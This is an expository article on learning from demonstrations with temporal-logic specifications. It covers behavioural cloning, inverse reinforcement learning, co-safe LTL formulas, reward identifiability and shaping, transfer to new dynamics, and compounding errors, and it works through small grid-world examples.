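# Learning from demonstrations with temporal-logic specifications: guiding behaviour in states the expert never visited

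## Demonstrations, decision processes and temporal logic

Learning from demonstration, or imitation learning, is a family of methods for teaching a machine a task from recordings of an expert doing it. Engineers use these methods when showing a task is easier or safer than programming it, typically for robot navigation and handling objects. Some methods also give the learner an explicit requirement in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how things unfold over time.

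Wen, Papusha and Topcu (2017), in *Learning from Demonstrations with High-Level Side Information*, tried the idea on a simulated robot on a ten-by-ten grid. The robot has to visit two green cells in either order and finish on a yellow one, without ever entering a red cell. An expert supplies several successful routes, which all start from the same blue cell. None passes through the upper right corner of the grid, so a robot placed there has to choose its first move without a demonstration to copy.

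The usual model for such a setting is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states (here, the cells) and a set of actions (up, down, left, right). A transition function T(s, a, s′) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, regardless of what happened earlier. A reward function R(s, a) assigns a number to each action in each state. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on, and a demonstration is a finite trajectory that the expert produced. A state is unvisited if it appears in no demonstration. A policy gives the probability of taking each action in each state.

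The last ingredient is the discount γ, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The value of a state under a policy is the expected discounted sum of rewards from there on:

V(s) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + … ], with s₀ = s.

A policy that maximises this sum may not complete the task, even when the reward looks sensible. In *Adaptive Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, ElSayed-Aly and Feng (2024) give an example in which a robot must collect an orange flag and a blue flag within 25 steps while avoiding a yellow one. Collecting the orange or blue flag earns a reward of 1, and γ is 0.9. A policy that picks up the blue flag at step 10 and never reaches the orange one is worth 0.9⁹, about 0.39. A policy that picks up the orange flag at step 16 and the blue one at step 20 completes the task but is worth only 0.9¹⁵ + 0.9¹⁹, about 0.34.

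### Two ways to learn from an expert

Behavioural cloning uses supervised learning to turn pairs of states and expert actions into a policy. The designer picks a class of functions, often a neural network, and a measure of the gap between predicted and demonstrated actions, such as the mean squared error, then adjusts the parameters until the gap over the recordings is small. The method needs no reward function and no knowledge of how the environment responds to actions, as *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) points out. In states the expert never visited, the fitted function still returns an action, but only because it must return one for every input. The survey *Learning from Observation* (2025) describes actions in such states as hallucinated.

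Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the expert's aims from demonstrations and derives a policy from them. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) posed the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. The inputs are the demonstrations and an MDP without a reward. Usually the designer also supplies features, which are numerical properties of states and actions, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. The output is the set of weights, along with a policy that does well under the resulting reward. According to the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), most algorithms alternate between adjusting the reward and re-optimising the policy for it until neither changes much.

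In its policy step, IRL needs either a model of the environment or access to it, whereas cloning needs only the recorded demonstrations. To find the policy that earns the most reward, the algorithm needs information about where actions lead. Wen and colleagues assume that the transition probabilities are known in advance, while other methods let the learner try actions in the environment.

IRL provides more guidance than cloning in places the expert never visited. Gammelli and colleagues compare the two using a robot that must cross a city quickly and has only an expert's routes to learn from. Cloning may learn to turn right at a particular intersection, which does not help at an intersection the expert never reached. IRL may learn a preference for roads with high speed limits and few stop signs, which applies anywhere in the city.

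IRL partly solves the problem of unvisited states, but it can only capture requirements that its features can express. For example, a preference for fast roads does not include the requirement to collect a passenger before heading for the airport. If the designer supplied no feature related to the passenger, no choice of weights will express that requirement.

### Formulas about sequences

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a language for expressing such requirements. Amir Pnueli proposed it in 1977 for verifying computer programs, and roboticists later adopted it for describing tasks. Its smallest units are atomic propositions, statements such as "the robot is in the lab" that are true or false in a given state. A labelling function maps each state to the set of propositions true in it.

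Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, use the floor plan of an office. A robot that leaves its charger in the lab, goes through the kitchen to the meeting room and comes back produces the sequence {lab, charger, wifi}, {lab, wifi}, {kitchen, wifi}, {room, wifi}, {lab, wifi}. Whether an LTL formula is true of the trip depends on this sequence alone. The exact path and the speed drop out, unless someone has defined propositions for them. (Signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL, works on real-valued quantities such as distance directly.)

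The labelling function covers every state, including those the expert never entered, which lets a formula guide behaviour there. For example, a red cell in the upper right corner of the ten-by-ten map is labelled "red" whether or not a demonstration went near it.

Four operators do most of the work. Read aloud, with the usual symbols in brackets, they go as follows:

- "Eventually goal" (F goal): the label "goal" appears at some position, now or later.
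- "Always not red" (G ¬red): the label "red" appears at no position from now on.
- "Next room" (X room): the label "room" appears at the very next position.
- "Not obstacle until goal" (¬obstacle U goal): "goal" appears at some position, and "obstacle" appears at no position before it.

The last one is worth working through on two short trajectories, where a dash means that neither label holds.

| | Position 0 | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
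|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory A | – | – | – | goal |
| Trajectory B | – | obstacle | – | goal |

A trajectory satisfies the formula if "goal" holds at some position and every earlier position is free of obstacles. In trajectory A, "goal" holds at position 3, and positions 0, 1 and 2 are free of obstacles, so A satisfies the formula. In trajectory B, "goal" holds only at position 3, but the robot hit an obstacle at position 1, so B violates the formula. A test based only on the final state would pass both trajectories, since B also reaches the goal.

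Wen and colleagues write "reach the goal without running into obstacles" as (¬obstacle U goal) ∧ F goal, where ∧ means "and". F goal is redundant but harmless, because the standard definition of "until" already requires the goal to be reached.

Operators can also be nested. "Always, if kitchen then next room" requires the robot to go to the meeting room immediately after every visit to the kitchen. "Always eventually kitchen" requires it to keep returning to the kitchen forever. The order of the operators matters, and even experts sometimes get it wrong. In one example, Tumova and colleagues want the robot to stay off an epoxy floor, which is "always not epoxy" (G ¬epoxy), but they print "not always epoxy" (¬G epoxy). A robot that spends all but one moment on the epoxy would satisfy the printed formula.

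### Why finite demonstrations call for co-safe formulas

An LTL formula is true or false of an infinite sequence, but a demonstration is finite. If the recording of trajectory A had ended at position 2, the robot would have met no obstacle and not yet reached the goal, so later steps could still satisfy or violate "not obstacle until goal". At position 3 the robot reaches the goal, so the sequence satisfies the formula whatever the robot does afterwards.

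Kupferman and Vardi (2001), in *Model Checking of Safety Properties*, define a good prefix for a formula as a finite opening stretch such that every infinite continuation of it satisfies the formula. A formula is co-safe if every sequence that satisfies it has a good prefix, so success can always be confirmed after finitely many steps.

Conversely, a violation of "always not red" is visible in finite time, at the first red cell, but its satisfaction never is, because even after a thousand steps without red, the next could be red. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) classify "eventually p", "p until r" and "next p" as co-safe, but not "always p". Violations of "next p" are also visible in finite time. "Always eventually p", the pattern for endless patrols, has neither property, so no finite recording could show whether it is satisfied or violated.

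Wen and colleagues use only co-safe formulas because their expert's recordings and tasks are finite. Most prohibitions can still be expressed in another form. For example, "never enter red" becomes "do not enter red until the task is done". Kwon and colleagues write their flag task this way. Their formula requires the robot to avoid yellow until it has one of the two wanted flags, and then to keep avoiding yellow until it has the other.

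Deciding whether an arbitrary LTL formula is co-safe is PSPACE-complete, which in practice means that the effort can grow exponentially with the length of the formula. Restricting the syntax avoids this check. A formula is guaranteed to be co-safe if it uses only "next", "until", "eventually", "and" and "or", with no "always", and applies "not" only to atomic propositions. Co-safe formulas are also convenient for learning because an automaton, a simple finite machine, can track progress towards satisfying them.

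With this restriction, the specification cannot constrain what the robot does after it succeeds. A robot that reaches the goal at position 3 and drives into an obstacle at position 4 still satisfies "not obstacle until goal". This cannot matter on the ten-by-ten map, because the robot cannot leave the yellow cell, but it could matter for an arm that keeps moving after it sets down a cup.

Another solution is to use LTL over finite traces, which evaluates a formula on the recording as it stands, so that "always" means "up to the end of the recording". *SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) uses this version to write safety rules for robots in simulated kitchens and on tabletops. One rule is that whenever the robot lets go of an object, the object must eventually settle. This version makes "always" available again, but the verdict covers only the recorded run.

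### The claim from 2017

Wen and colleagues argued in 2017 that existing IRL methods "do not infer underlying high-level tasks", so the robot's behaviour at newly visited states may fail the actual requirements. They proposed giving the learner the high-level task as a co-safe formula. They thus claim both that demonstrations are not enough and that a formula supplies what is missing, but the second claim does not follow from the first.

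Wen and colleagues give two reasons why demonstrations alone are insufficient. First, a learned policy can match the expert's average features, or assign high probability to the expert's actions, and still conflict with a goal that was not explicit in the demonstrations. Second, the older methods give no guarantee in advance about how the policy will perform outside the sample.

Innes and Ramamoorthy (2020), in *Elaborating on Learned Demonstrations with Temporal Logic Specifications*, add more practical reasons for supplementing demonstrations with specifications. Some tasks are hard to demonstrate well. For example, a person demonstrating pouring by remote control may shake and spill. Other requirements can be stated in one sentence but take an enormous amount of data to demonstrate. Their example is a rule against moving the hand above a certain speed near a fragile object. A learner would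 need many recordings, with and without fragile objects nearby, to distinguish that rule from incidental features of the expert's movements.

More recently, Huang and colleagues checked seven large pre-trained robot policies against their temporal rules and found violations in runs that had completed the task. This confirms, on far more capable systems, that a robot can finish a task while violating requirements on how to do it. The evidence is indirect and does not test the 2017 claim, which was about IRL and unvisited states in particular.

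The word "existing" in the first assertion is out of date. Tumova and colleagues cite work by Shah and others from 2018 and by Chou and others from 2022 that learns LTL formulas from demonstrations, so some methods now do try to infer the high-level task. It is hard to dispute the narrower claim that a method which only fits a reward or a policy to the recordings may go wrong in states they don't cover. One clear case is enough to establish this, because the claim is only that it may happen.

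Wen and colleagues say that the formula lets the robot learn general policies even when expert examples are scarce, but they do not say that it could replace the examples. By their own account, a task description may not capture everything one wants from a good policy, and many routes will satisfy the formula, with only the demonstrations giving the robot a basis for choosing among them.

In states the expert never visited, the learner assumes that the formula expresses the requirement people actually have, and that the labelling function and transition probabilities are correct there. None of this comes from the demonstrations. If the labelling function marked a red cell in the upper right corner of the map as white, the robot could drive into it and still satisfy the formula under the wrong label, and the error would not show up in any recording.

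## Why many different tasks fit the same demonstrations

Suppose a robot moves on a 3-by-3 grid. It can go up, down, left or right, and a move into the outer wall leaves it where it is. The expert starts in the top left corner and takes the shortest route to the goal in the top right corner, where the run ends. A red cell lies directly below the goal.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
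| Top | start | – | goal |
| Middle | – | – | red |
| Bottom | – | – | – |

In every demonstration, the expert moves right twice. Its task may be "reach the goal" or "reach the goal without entering red". An expert with either task would walk along the top row, because the shortest route happens to avoid red. More demonstrations from the same start would not reveal which task the expert has, since an optimal expert would repeat the same two moves.

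The tasks lead to different routes from the bottom right corner. A robot that only has to reach the goal goes up through the red cell and arrives in 2 steps. A robot that also has to avoid red goes left, up, up and right, which takes 4 steps. This difference matters even if the robot never starts in that corner, because small errors can carry it off the expert's route.

The demonstrations fix the action in the top left and top centre cells, and the run ends at the goal, which leaves six unvisited cells. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in a given state, and it can take any of four actions in each unvisited cell. So 4⁶ = 4,096 deterministic policies agree with every demonstration, and all of them get a perfect score under behavioural cloning.

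Only 95 of these policies reach the goal from every cell. The rest leave the robot pushing against a wall or going in circles from at least one cell. If the red cell is off limits, there are 11 ways to fill in the other five unvisited cells so that the robot always reaches the goal without entering it. The red cell itself can then be assigned any of the four actions, which makes 44 policies.

IRL has the same difficulty. Suppose each move has a reward of −1 and γ is 0.9. From the bottom right corner, the route through red is worth −1 − 0.9 = −1.9, and the detour is worth −(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729), about −3.44. A penalty for entering red makes the detour better once it exceeds about 1.54. But the expert's route never touches red, so every penalty from zero upwards fits the demonstrations equally well. We can't even tell from them whether the expert dislikes red, because with a bonus of 0.5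 for entering it, the top row is still the best route from the start.

### Potential shaping

Another ambiguity remains even if the expert visits every cell and the learner knows exactly what the expert does there. Potential shaping is a way of changing a reward function without changing which policies are best. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described it in 1999. Choose any bounded function Φ that assigns a number to each state, with zero at states where the run ends, and define a new reward:

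R̃(s, a) = R(s, a) + Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s′)],

where s′ is the next state and E is the average over where the action may lead. The robot collects Φ(s) when it acts in s and pays γΦ(s′) for the state it moves to. Over a whole trajectory, the extra terms add up, on average, to

[Φ(s₀) − γΦ(s₁)] + γ[Φ(s₁) − γΦ(s₂)] + γ²[Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₃)] + … = Φ(s₀).

Summing the shaping rewards along a trajectory cancels the potentials of all later states and leaves only Φ(s₀). This term depends on where the robot starts, not on what it does, so shaping adds the same amount to the value of every policy from that state. The ranking of policies therefore stays the same, including which one is best.

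On the grid, let Φ be 5 in the top centre cell and 0 everywhere else. Moving right from the start now has a reward of −1 − 4.5 = −5.5, and moving right from the top centre has a reward of −1 + 5 = 4. The whole route is still worth −5.5 + 0.9 × 4 = −1.9. An expert with these rewards would behave just like one who only wants to reach the goal quickly, though someone reading the rewards might conclude that the expert dislikes entering the top centre cell and likes leaving it.

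### What the identifiability theorems assume

Shaping shows that some rewards are indistinguishable. To prove that nothing else is, theorists need a model of how the expert chooses. Most use an entropy-regularised expert, who maximises reward plus a bonus for acting randomly. Such an expert takes every action with positive probability and prefers better ones:

π(a | s) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q(s, a′),

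where Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and then continuing as well as possible, bonus included, and the sum runs over all actions a′. If one action is worth 1 more than another, the expert takes it e times as often, or about 2.7 times.

Kang's *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (2026) gives a short proof that shaping also leaves the entropy-regularised policy unchanged. Shaping adds Φ(s) to Q(s, a) for every action in s, so a factor of exp Φ(s) appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the policy and cancels. Conversely, if two rewards produce the same entropy-regularised policy, they differ by shaping. Kang credits this result to the economists Magnac and Thesmar, who proved it in 2002 for models of consumer and business decisions, and to Cao and colleagues, who proved it for IRL in 2021.

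Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) extend the result to continuous states and actions, such as the joint angles of an arm, in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They prove that, for fixed dynamics and a fixed distribution of starting states, an entropy-regularised expert's behaviour determines the reward only up to shaping and changes on sets that the expert visits with probability zero.

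A situation that the expert has not visited can still have nonzero probability. An entropy-regularised expert eventually tries everything, so the sets with probability zero contain only situations that no policy could reach from the start, such as a walled-off room or a cell too far away to reach before the run ends. On the 3-by-3 grid, this expert would sometimes enter red and the bottom right corner.

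With unlimited recordings of such an expert, a learner could tell the two tasks apart, because a penalty for entering red is not a form of shaping. Shaping would change the reward for pushing against a wall by (1 − γ)Φ(s), since the robot stays in place. The red penalty doesn't change that reward, so Φ would have to be zero in every cell next to a wall. Φ would also have to be zero in the centre cell, because moving up from there has the same reward under both tasks. Shaping with Φ equal to zero everywhere changes no rewards, so it cannot produce the red penalty.

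The theorems assume the learner has seen everything the expert would ever do, so they understate the uncertainty that remains when recordings are limited. For example, if one run in a thousand enters a particular cell, a set of a hundred runs has about a 90% chance of missing it.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) compares several models of the expert, including a perfectly optimal one. It also lets the reward depend on the outcome of an action, R(s, a, s′), which adds another ambiguity. If an action can lead to several states, raising the reward for one outcome and lowering it for another can leave the action's average reward unchanged. Skalse and Abate call this S′-redistribution. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) returns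 to rewards that don't depend on the outcome and requires the data to cover all states and actions.

| Result | Model of the expert | Held fixed | Left undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kang | Entropy-regularised | Dynamics, discount | Shaping |
| Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour | Entropy-regularised, with a limited number of steps | Dynamics, starting distribution | Shaping, and rewards in situations no policy can reach |
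| Van der Laan and colleagues | Entropy-regularised, with data covering all states and actions | Dynamics, discount | Shaping |
| Skalse and Abate, noisy expert | Entropy-regularised, or random in a similar way | Dynamics, discount | Shaping and S′-redistribution |
| Skalse and Abate, optimal expert | Takes all the optimal actions in every state, and no others | Dynamics, discount | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |

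Skalse and Abate show that if the expert is noisy and the robot works in the same environment as the expert, every reward that fits the expert's behaviour ranks all policies in the same order, so the remaining ambiguity does no harm. If the expert is optimal, the rewards have the same best policies but may rank the others differently. Both results assume that the learner knows the expert's policy in every state and has the right model of the expert. Skalse and Abate call the second assumption unrealistic.

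Van der Laan and colleagues point out that the undetermined set always includes one especially simple reward, the logarithm of the expert's own policy, log π(a | s). This reward amounts to "do what the expert does" and contains no information about goals or red cells. In the original environment, it still gives the correct difference in value between any two policies. A learner can therefore predict behaviour perfectly there without knowing what the expert wants.

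### When the dynamics change

The usual argument for IRL is that a reward should still be useful when the environment changes. Suppose a learner has recovered the shaped reward from the grid, with Φ equal to 5 in the top centre cell, and stored it as a table of cells and actions. Someone then rewires the robot so that in the top left cell, "down" moves it right and "right" moves it down. The task is still easy, because the robot only has to choose "down" and then "right".

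A robot planning with the shaped table never reaches the goal, because the shaping penalties and rewards that cancelled out under the old dynamics no longer do. In the top left cell, the table gives a reward of −5.5 for "right" but only −1 for "down", which now also leads to the top centre. Leaving the top centre still gives a reward of 4, even if the robot goes back to the left. The robot therefore moves back and forth between the two cells forever, which has a value of (−1 + 0.9 × 4) / (1 − 0.81), or about 13.7, compared with 2.6 for going to the goal.

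Skalse and Abate prove that if the learner's data leave the reward ambiguous up to S′-redistribution, and the new dynamics differ from the old in even one state, then some reward that fits the data has the wrong optimal policies in the new environment. Their measure of distance between rewards runs from 0 to 1, and two rewards that fit the data equally well can be at distance 1.

The theorem requires rewards that depend on outcomes. On the original grid, moving right from the top centre always leads to the goal, so a reward of 1,000 for "moved right but slid down into red" would change nothing because the robot never slides. On a wet floor where it slides once in a hundred tries, that reward would dominate its plans, so even a tiny change in the dynamics can spoil the result. If the reward can depend only on the state and the action, written R(s, a), it can't be redistributed between outcomes,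 and the theorem does not apply. Shaping can still cause trouble in that case, as the rewired robot shows.

Changing the discount can have a similar effect without any rewiring, and the theorem then requires only that shaping is possible and that actions have some effect on where the robot goes. For example, suppose Φ is 50 in the top centre and the robot plans with γ = 0.99 instead of 0.9. Moving from that cell to the goal earns 49. Pushing up against the outer wall leaves the robot where it is and earns −1 + 50 − 45 = 4 each time. Doing so forever gives a discounted total of 40 with γ = 0.9 but 400 with γ = 0.99, so the robot now stays against the wall and never reaches the goal.

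Under different assumptions, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) prove in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a reward learned from a single expert does transfer approximately to dynamics close enough to the original. This is consistent with Skalse and Abate's result because Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour consider only rewards that depend on state and action alone and come from a bounded set, which excludes a hidden reward of 1,000 for sliding. Whether a small change in dynamics is dangerous therefore depends on which rewards the learner considers possible.

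### Narrowing the set with assumptions or more experts

Economists often remove the ambiguity by assuming that the reward of one action in each state is known, for example zero. This anchor fixes Φ. In Kang's example, a study of bus maintenance, the anchor is replacing the engine, whose cost the researcher puts into the model. With such an anchor, an entropy-regularised expert's policy determines the whole reward. If the anchor is wrong, the result is a shaped version of the true reward, which still works in the original environment but may fail elsewhere, like the table in the rewired robot.

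Another way to rule out wrong rewards is to watch experts pursue the same aim under different dynamics. The shaped table explains the expert's behaviour on the original grid, but it predicts that an expert with rewired controls would shuttle back and forth. One recording of that expert going to the goal would rule the table out. In general, a wrong reward fits the demonstrations from both environments only if it differs from the true one by a change that counts as shaping in both.

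Rolland and colleagues derived a test from this in 2022. Each environment has one free number Φ(s) per state, so its shaping functions form a space with |S| dimensions, where |S| is the number of states. Adding a constant to all rewards counts as shaping in every environment. If the spaces for two environments share only these constant shifts, together they span 2|S| − 1 dimensions, or 17 for nine states. The two experts' policies then determine the reward up to a constant, which is enough for transfer to any dynamics.

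The test works if the learner knows both policies exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use an example with two states and two actions to show how badly it can fail otherwise. The true reward is 1 in one state and 0 in the other. In the first environment the actions have no effect, and in the second only one action in one state has a very slight effect. The environments pass the test because any effect above zero is enough. But both experts also look almost optimal under the opposite of the true reward, because they have little influence over which state they end up in. In a third environment, where the robot can choose to stay in the state with the higher true reward, a robot that optimizes the reversed reward will leave it.

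They therefore replace the yes-or-no test with an angle θ that measures how different the two spaces of shaping functions are. If both experts are within ε̂ of optimal under the learned reward, the loss in any new environment is at most

ε = ε̂ / (ησ sin²(θ/2)),

where η and σ are constants that depend on the randomness bonus and the set of possible rewards. For small angles, halving θ makes the bound four times as large.

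The experiment used a simulated grid with wind. One expert acted under a north wind and another under an east wind, and the learned reward was then tested under a south wind and in still air with the controls shifted. The reward transferred better when the wind was stronger, as the theorem predicts. But the experiment used between 1,000 and a million demonstrations per expert, far more than anyone would collect from a person steering a robot. The guaranteed bound is also very loose. For the usual entropy bonus, it contains a factor of exp(2RH/τ), where R is the largest reward, H is 1/(1 − γ) and τ is the weight of the bonus. With R = τ = 1 and γ = 0.9, this factor alone is about 485 million.

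A more basic limit for unvisited states is that the theorem requires every policy to visit every state with at least some minimum probability. This condition can hold if, for example, runs can start anywhere, but it fails in the 3-by-3 grid because every run starts in the same state.

### Choosing which environments to show the expert

If demonstrations are hard to collect but the environment is easy to change, the learner can choose which environments to watch the expert in. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this that does not require visiting every state. The method first cycles through the available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then picks the environment in which a demonstration should add the most information in the directions where the estimate is still uncertain.

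The tests used sets of 100 random mazes with 49 cells each. A version that skipped the initial cycle did as well with 20 demonstrations as simple rotation through the mazes did with 100. This version often picked mazes that the expert could not solve. When walls block all the goals, an entropy-regularised expert wanders evenly, which shows that the remaining cells are all worth the same.

They also generated sets of ten random environments with 20 states, collected 100 demonstrations and measured the worst loss over 1,000 environments that the learner had not seen. In the "evenly different" sets, every pair of environments differed by about the same amount. In the "mixed" sets, some environments were near-duplicates and others differed more from the rest.

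| Method | Evenly different (loss × 100) | Mixed (loss × 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no initial cycle | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Simple rotation | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Behavioural cloning, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| IRL, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |

In the last two rows, a reward learned in one environment transferred worse than a copied policy, contrary to the standard argument for IRL. The learner's only features were the identities of the state and the action, so it could not carry over a general preference, such as one for fast roads. IRL's advantage in new environments comes largely from good features and can disappear without them.

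The theory guarantees that the loss shrinks with more demonstrations in the environments the learner can choose. In other environments, an additional error remains however many demonstrations the learner sees, because some parts of the reward make no difference in any environment it could choose. The guarantee covers only the version with the initial cycle, although the version without it did better in these tests. So far the method applies to small, finite environments and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features.

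### Choosing a central reward

When there is only one environment and no prospect of more data, the learner has to choose among the rewards that fit. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, distinguish three approaches: take any reward that fits and hope it is the right one, choose the policy with the smallest worst-case loss, or choose the policy with the smallest average loss. They prefer minimising the average loss because the first approach is too optimistic and minimising the worst-case loss can be too cautious and hard to compute.

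A policy's value is a weighted sum of rewards, so its average value over many reward functions equals its value under the average reward function. The learner only has to find this average, the centroid of the set, and plan with it. The result depends on how the learner weights the reward functions. Lazzati and Metelli show that weighting all rewards between −1 and 1 equally makes some expert policies more likely than others before the learner sees any data, and they choose a set of rewards that avoids this bias.

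For an optimal expert, their algorithm assigns a reward of 1 to the expert's action in each visited state and 0 to every other action there. In unvisited states, every action gets 1/A, where A is the number of actions. In their simulations on a ten-by-ten grid with reversed controls, robots that planned with such rewards tended to replay the expert's actions wherever they could.

The algorithm assumes that runs never end, so suppose that the expert on the 3-by-3 grid keeps pressing "right" at the goal. Every action in the six unvisited cells then gets a reward of 0.25, and "right" gets 1 in the top row. From the bottom right corner, going up through red is worth 0.25 + 0.225 + 8.1, or about 8.6, while the detour is worth about 8.0. The robot drives through red because that is the quickest way back to the cells the expert visited. The centroid is a sensible compromise between rewards, but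 it cannot add a rule against entering red when no demonstration shows one.

### What "demonstrations alone fail" means

Which tasks can be ruled out depends on which demonstrations are recorded. If the expert also starts once in the bottom right corner and takes the detour, "reach the goal" as fast as possible no longer explains the behaviour. But the added demonstration implies only that the penalty for red is at least 1.54. A penalty of 2 would fit, yet on a larger map where the detour takes six steps instead of four, a robot with that penalty would drive through red, because that route scores −3.9 and the detour about −4.7. The formula "not red until goal" forbids this however long the detour is.

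The learned behaviour also depends on the choice of features. If the only feature is the number of moves, the learner will go through red from the corner without indicating any uncertainty. If there is a feature for red, the demonstrations along the top row don't determine its weight, and a learner that penalizes large weights will set it to zero. But if the expert had avoided other red cells elsewhere on the map, and all red cells shared a single weight, the learned weight would also apply to the red cell below the goal. Some tasks need memory, such as visiting two green cells in either order, and a reward that depends only on the current cell and action can't express them.

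The same recordings can support different conclusions depending on what the learner assumes about the expert. When the best route avoids red even without a penalty, a thousand runs that never touch red are no evidence of a penalty if the learner assumes the expert is perfectly optimal. They are evidence if it assumes the expert sometimes strays, because an expert who did not mind red would probably have entered it at some point.

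Wen and colleagues' claim that demonstrations are not enough therefore holds for particular combinations of recordings, features and assumptions, including the grid with its single start and optimal expert. Inferring a formula instead of a reward leads to the same problem, because "eventually goal" and "not red until goal" are both true of every demonstration.

If a person supplies the formula, it reduces the 4,096 policies to 44 without another recording, but these 44 still differ a great deal. Under one of them, a robot in the centre cell, two steps from the goal, moves down, left, up, up, right and right. This policy satisfies the formula, and the learner's only reason to reject it is the expert's habit of taking short routes.

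## How a learned policy ends up in states the expert never visited

On the 3-by-3 grid, the expert goes right twice and never enters the centre cell. A robot trained on its demonstrations can still end up there in three ways:

- **Its own error.** It goes down instead of right in the top centre cell.
- **A new starting state.** Someone puts it in the centre cell at the beginning of a run.
- **A changed environment.** Someone builds a wall between the start and the top centre cell, and the shortest way to the goal now leads through the centre.

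Copying the expert more accurately makes the first less likely but does nothing about the other two. With the new wall, even the expert would go through the centre.

### How small errors compound

Behavioural cloning measures a policy's error in the states the expert visited. Once the policy is running, its own actions determine which states come next. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, bounded how much this can worsen performance. Suppose a run lasts T steps, each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1, and the policy's average error rate in the expert's states is e. The policy's expected total penalty is then at most eT² higher than the expert's.

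The proof multiplies the probability of an error by the most that an error can add to the total cost. Until its first error, the policy stays in states that the expert would also visit, where its error rate averages e. The probability of at least one error in T steps is therefore at most eT. After an error, the recordings give no information about what the policy will do, so the proof assumes the worst, a cost of 1 at every step. This adds at most T, so the expected added cost is at most eT × T = eT².

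With e = 0.01 and T = 100, the bound is 100. That is also the largest possible loss for a run at one unit per step, so the bound excludes nothing. If errors did not compound, and each added one unit of loss, the expected loss would be 0.01 × 100 = 1. The bound falls to 1 only if the policy makes no more than one error in 10,000 steps.

A loss of 100 is possible because e is an average. A policy that always gets the first step wrong, but would copy the expert in the other 99 states, has an error rate of 0.01. If that first step takes the robot over a ledge, it incurs a loss at every step of the run. If the policy instead has a 1% chance of error at every step, and the robot never recovers from an error, the expected loss is about 37.

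### Asking the expert about the learner's states

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Run the policy and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert which action it would take in each of them.
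4. Add the answers to the data, retrain on everything and repeat from step 2.

If the robot strays into the centre cell during training, the expert might answer "up", and the next policy can learn to return to the top row.

The bound then becomes uTe, where e is the error rate in the states that the policy reaches. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. On the grid, going down from the top centre adds two moves. With u = 2, e = 0.01 and T = 100, the bound is 2. Near a ledge, u can be as large as 100, and then DAgger's guarantee is no better than the old one.

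DAgger requires an expert who stays available during training and a robot that can safely run a policy that is still poor. The expert also gives the correct action only for states that the policy reaches. If every run starts in the top left corner and the policy has learned the top row, the expert never says what to do in the bottom right corner.

### When cloning avoids the quadratic loss

The classical bound is based on the share of steps that are wrong. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) instead uses the share of runs that contain any error. If 1% of runs contain an error and the loss on a run is at most 100, the expected loss is at most 1.

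They prove that cloning can keep this share small if it uses the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy for giving the expert's action a low probability. For a deterministic expert, the expected loss is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

8R log(2|Π|/δ) / n,

where n is the number of demonstrations, R is the largest possible total reward and |Π| is the number of policies the learner can choose from. At one unit per step, R equals T, so the loss grows in proportion to T rather than T². The constants are still large. On the 3-by-3 grid there are 4⁸ = 65,536 deterministic policies, and for T = 100 and 95% confidence, the bound falls to 1 only after about 11,800 demonstrations.

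The result requires the expert's policy to be among those the learner can choose. The learner must also use the same function at every step, as most neural-network policies do, because otherwise log |Π| grows with T and the loss again grows quadratically with T. Under these conditions, no method that queries the expert, including DAgger, can do better in general. If the expert's policy is stochastic, the number of demonstrations required can grow with T² even for a learner that queries the expert.

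In experiments with a simulated walker and the Atari game BeamRider, Foster and colleagues found that the loss did not grow with the length of the run. They gave the learner the same type of neural network as the expert, which ensured that it could represent the expert's policy. When the expert is a person, there is no guarantee that the learner can do so. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) reports that, in tasks where the learner sees only part of the state, the loss depended strongly on run length for cloning and less strongly for DAgger. The paper attributes this to the learner's class of policies not containing the expert's.

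The problem can be worse with continuous movements, because a copied action is almost never exactly right. If each step enlarges a deviation by 10%, one millimetre becomes nearly 14 metres after 100 steps. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, prove that two common practices prevent this exponential growth without asking the expert anything more. When deviations die out on their own under a fixed series of commands, the policy can predict several actions at once and carry them out without checking the state in between. Otherwise, engineers can add random noise to the expert's actions while recording, so that the demonstrations also show how to correct small deviations.

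### New starts and changed environments

These guarantees assume that the robot starts where the expert did and that its actions have the same effects. They don't cover a run that begins in the bottom right corner.

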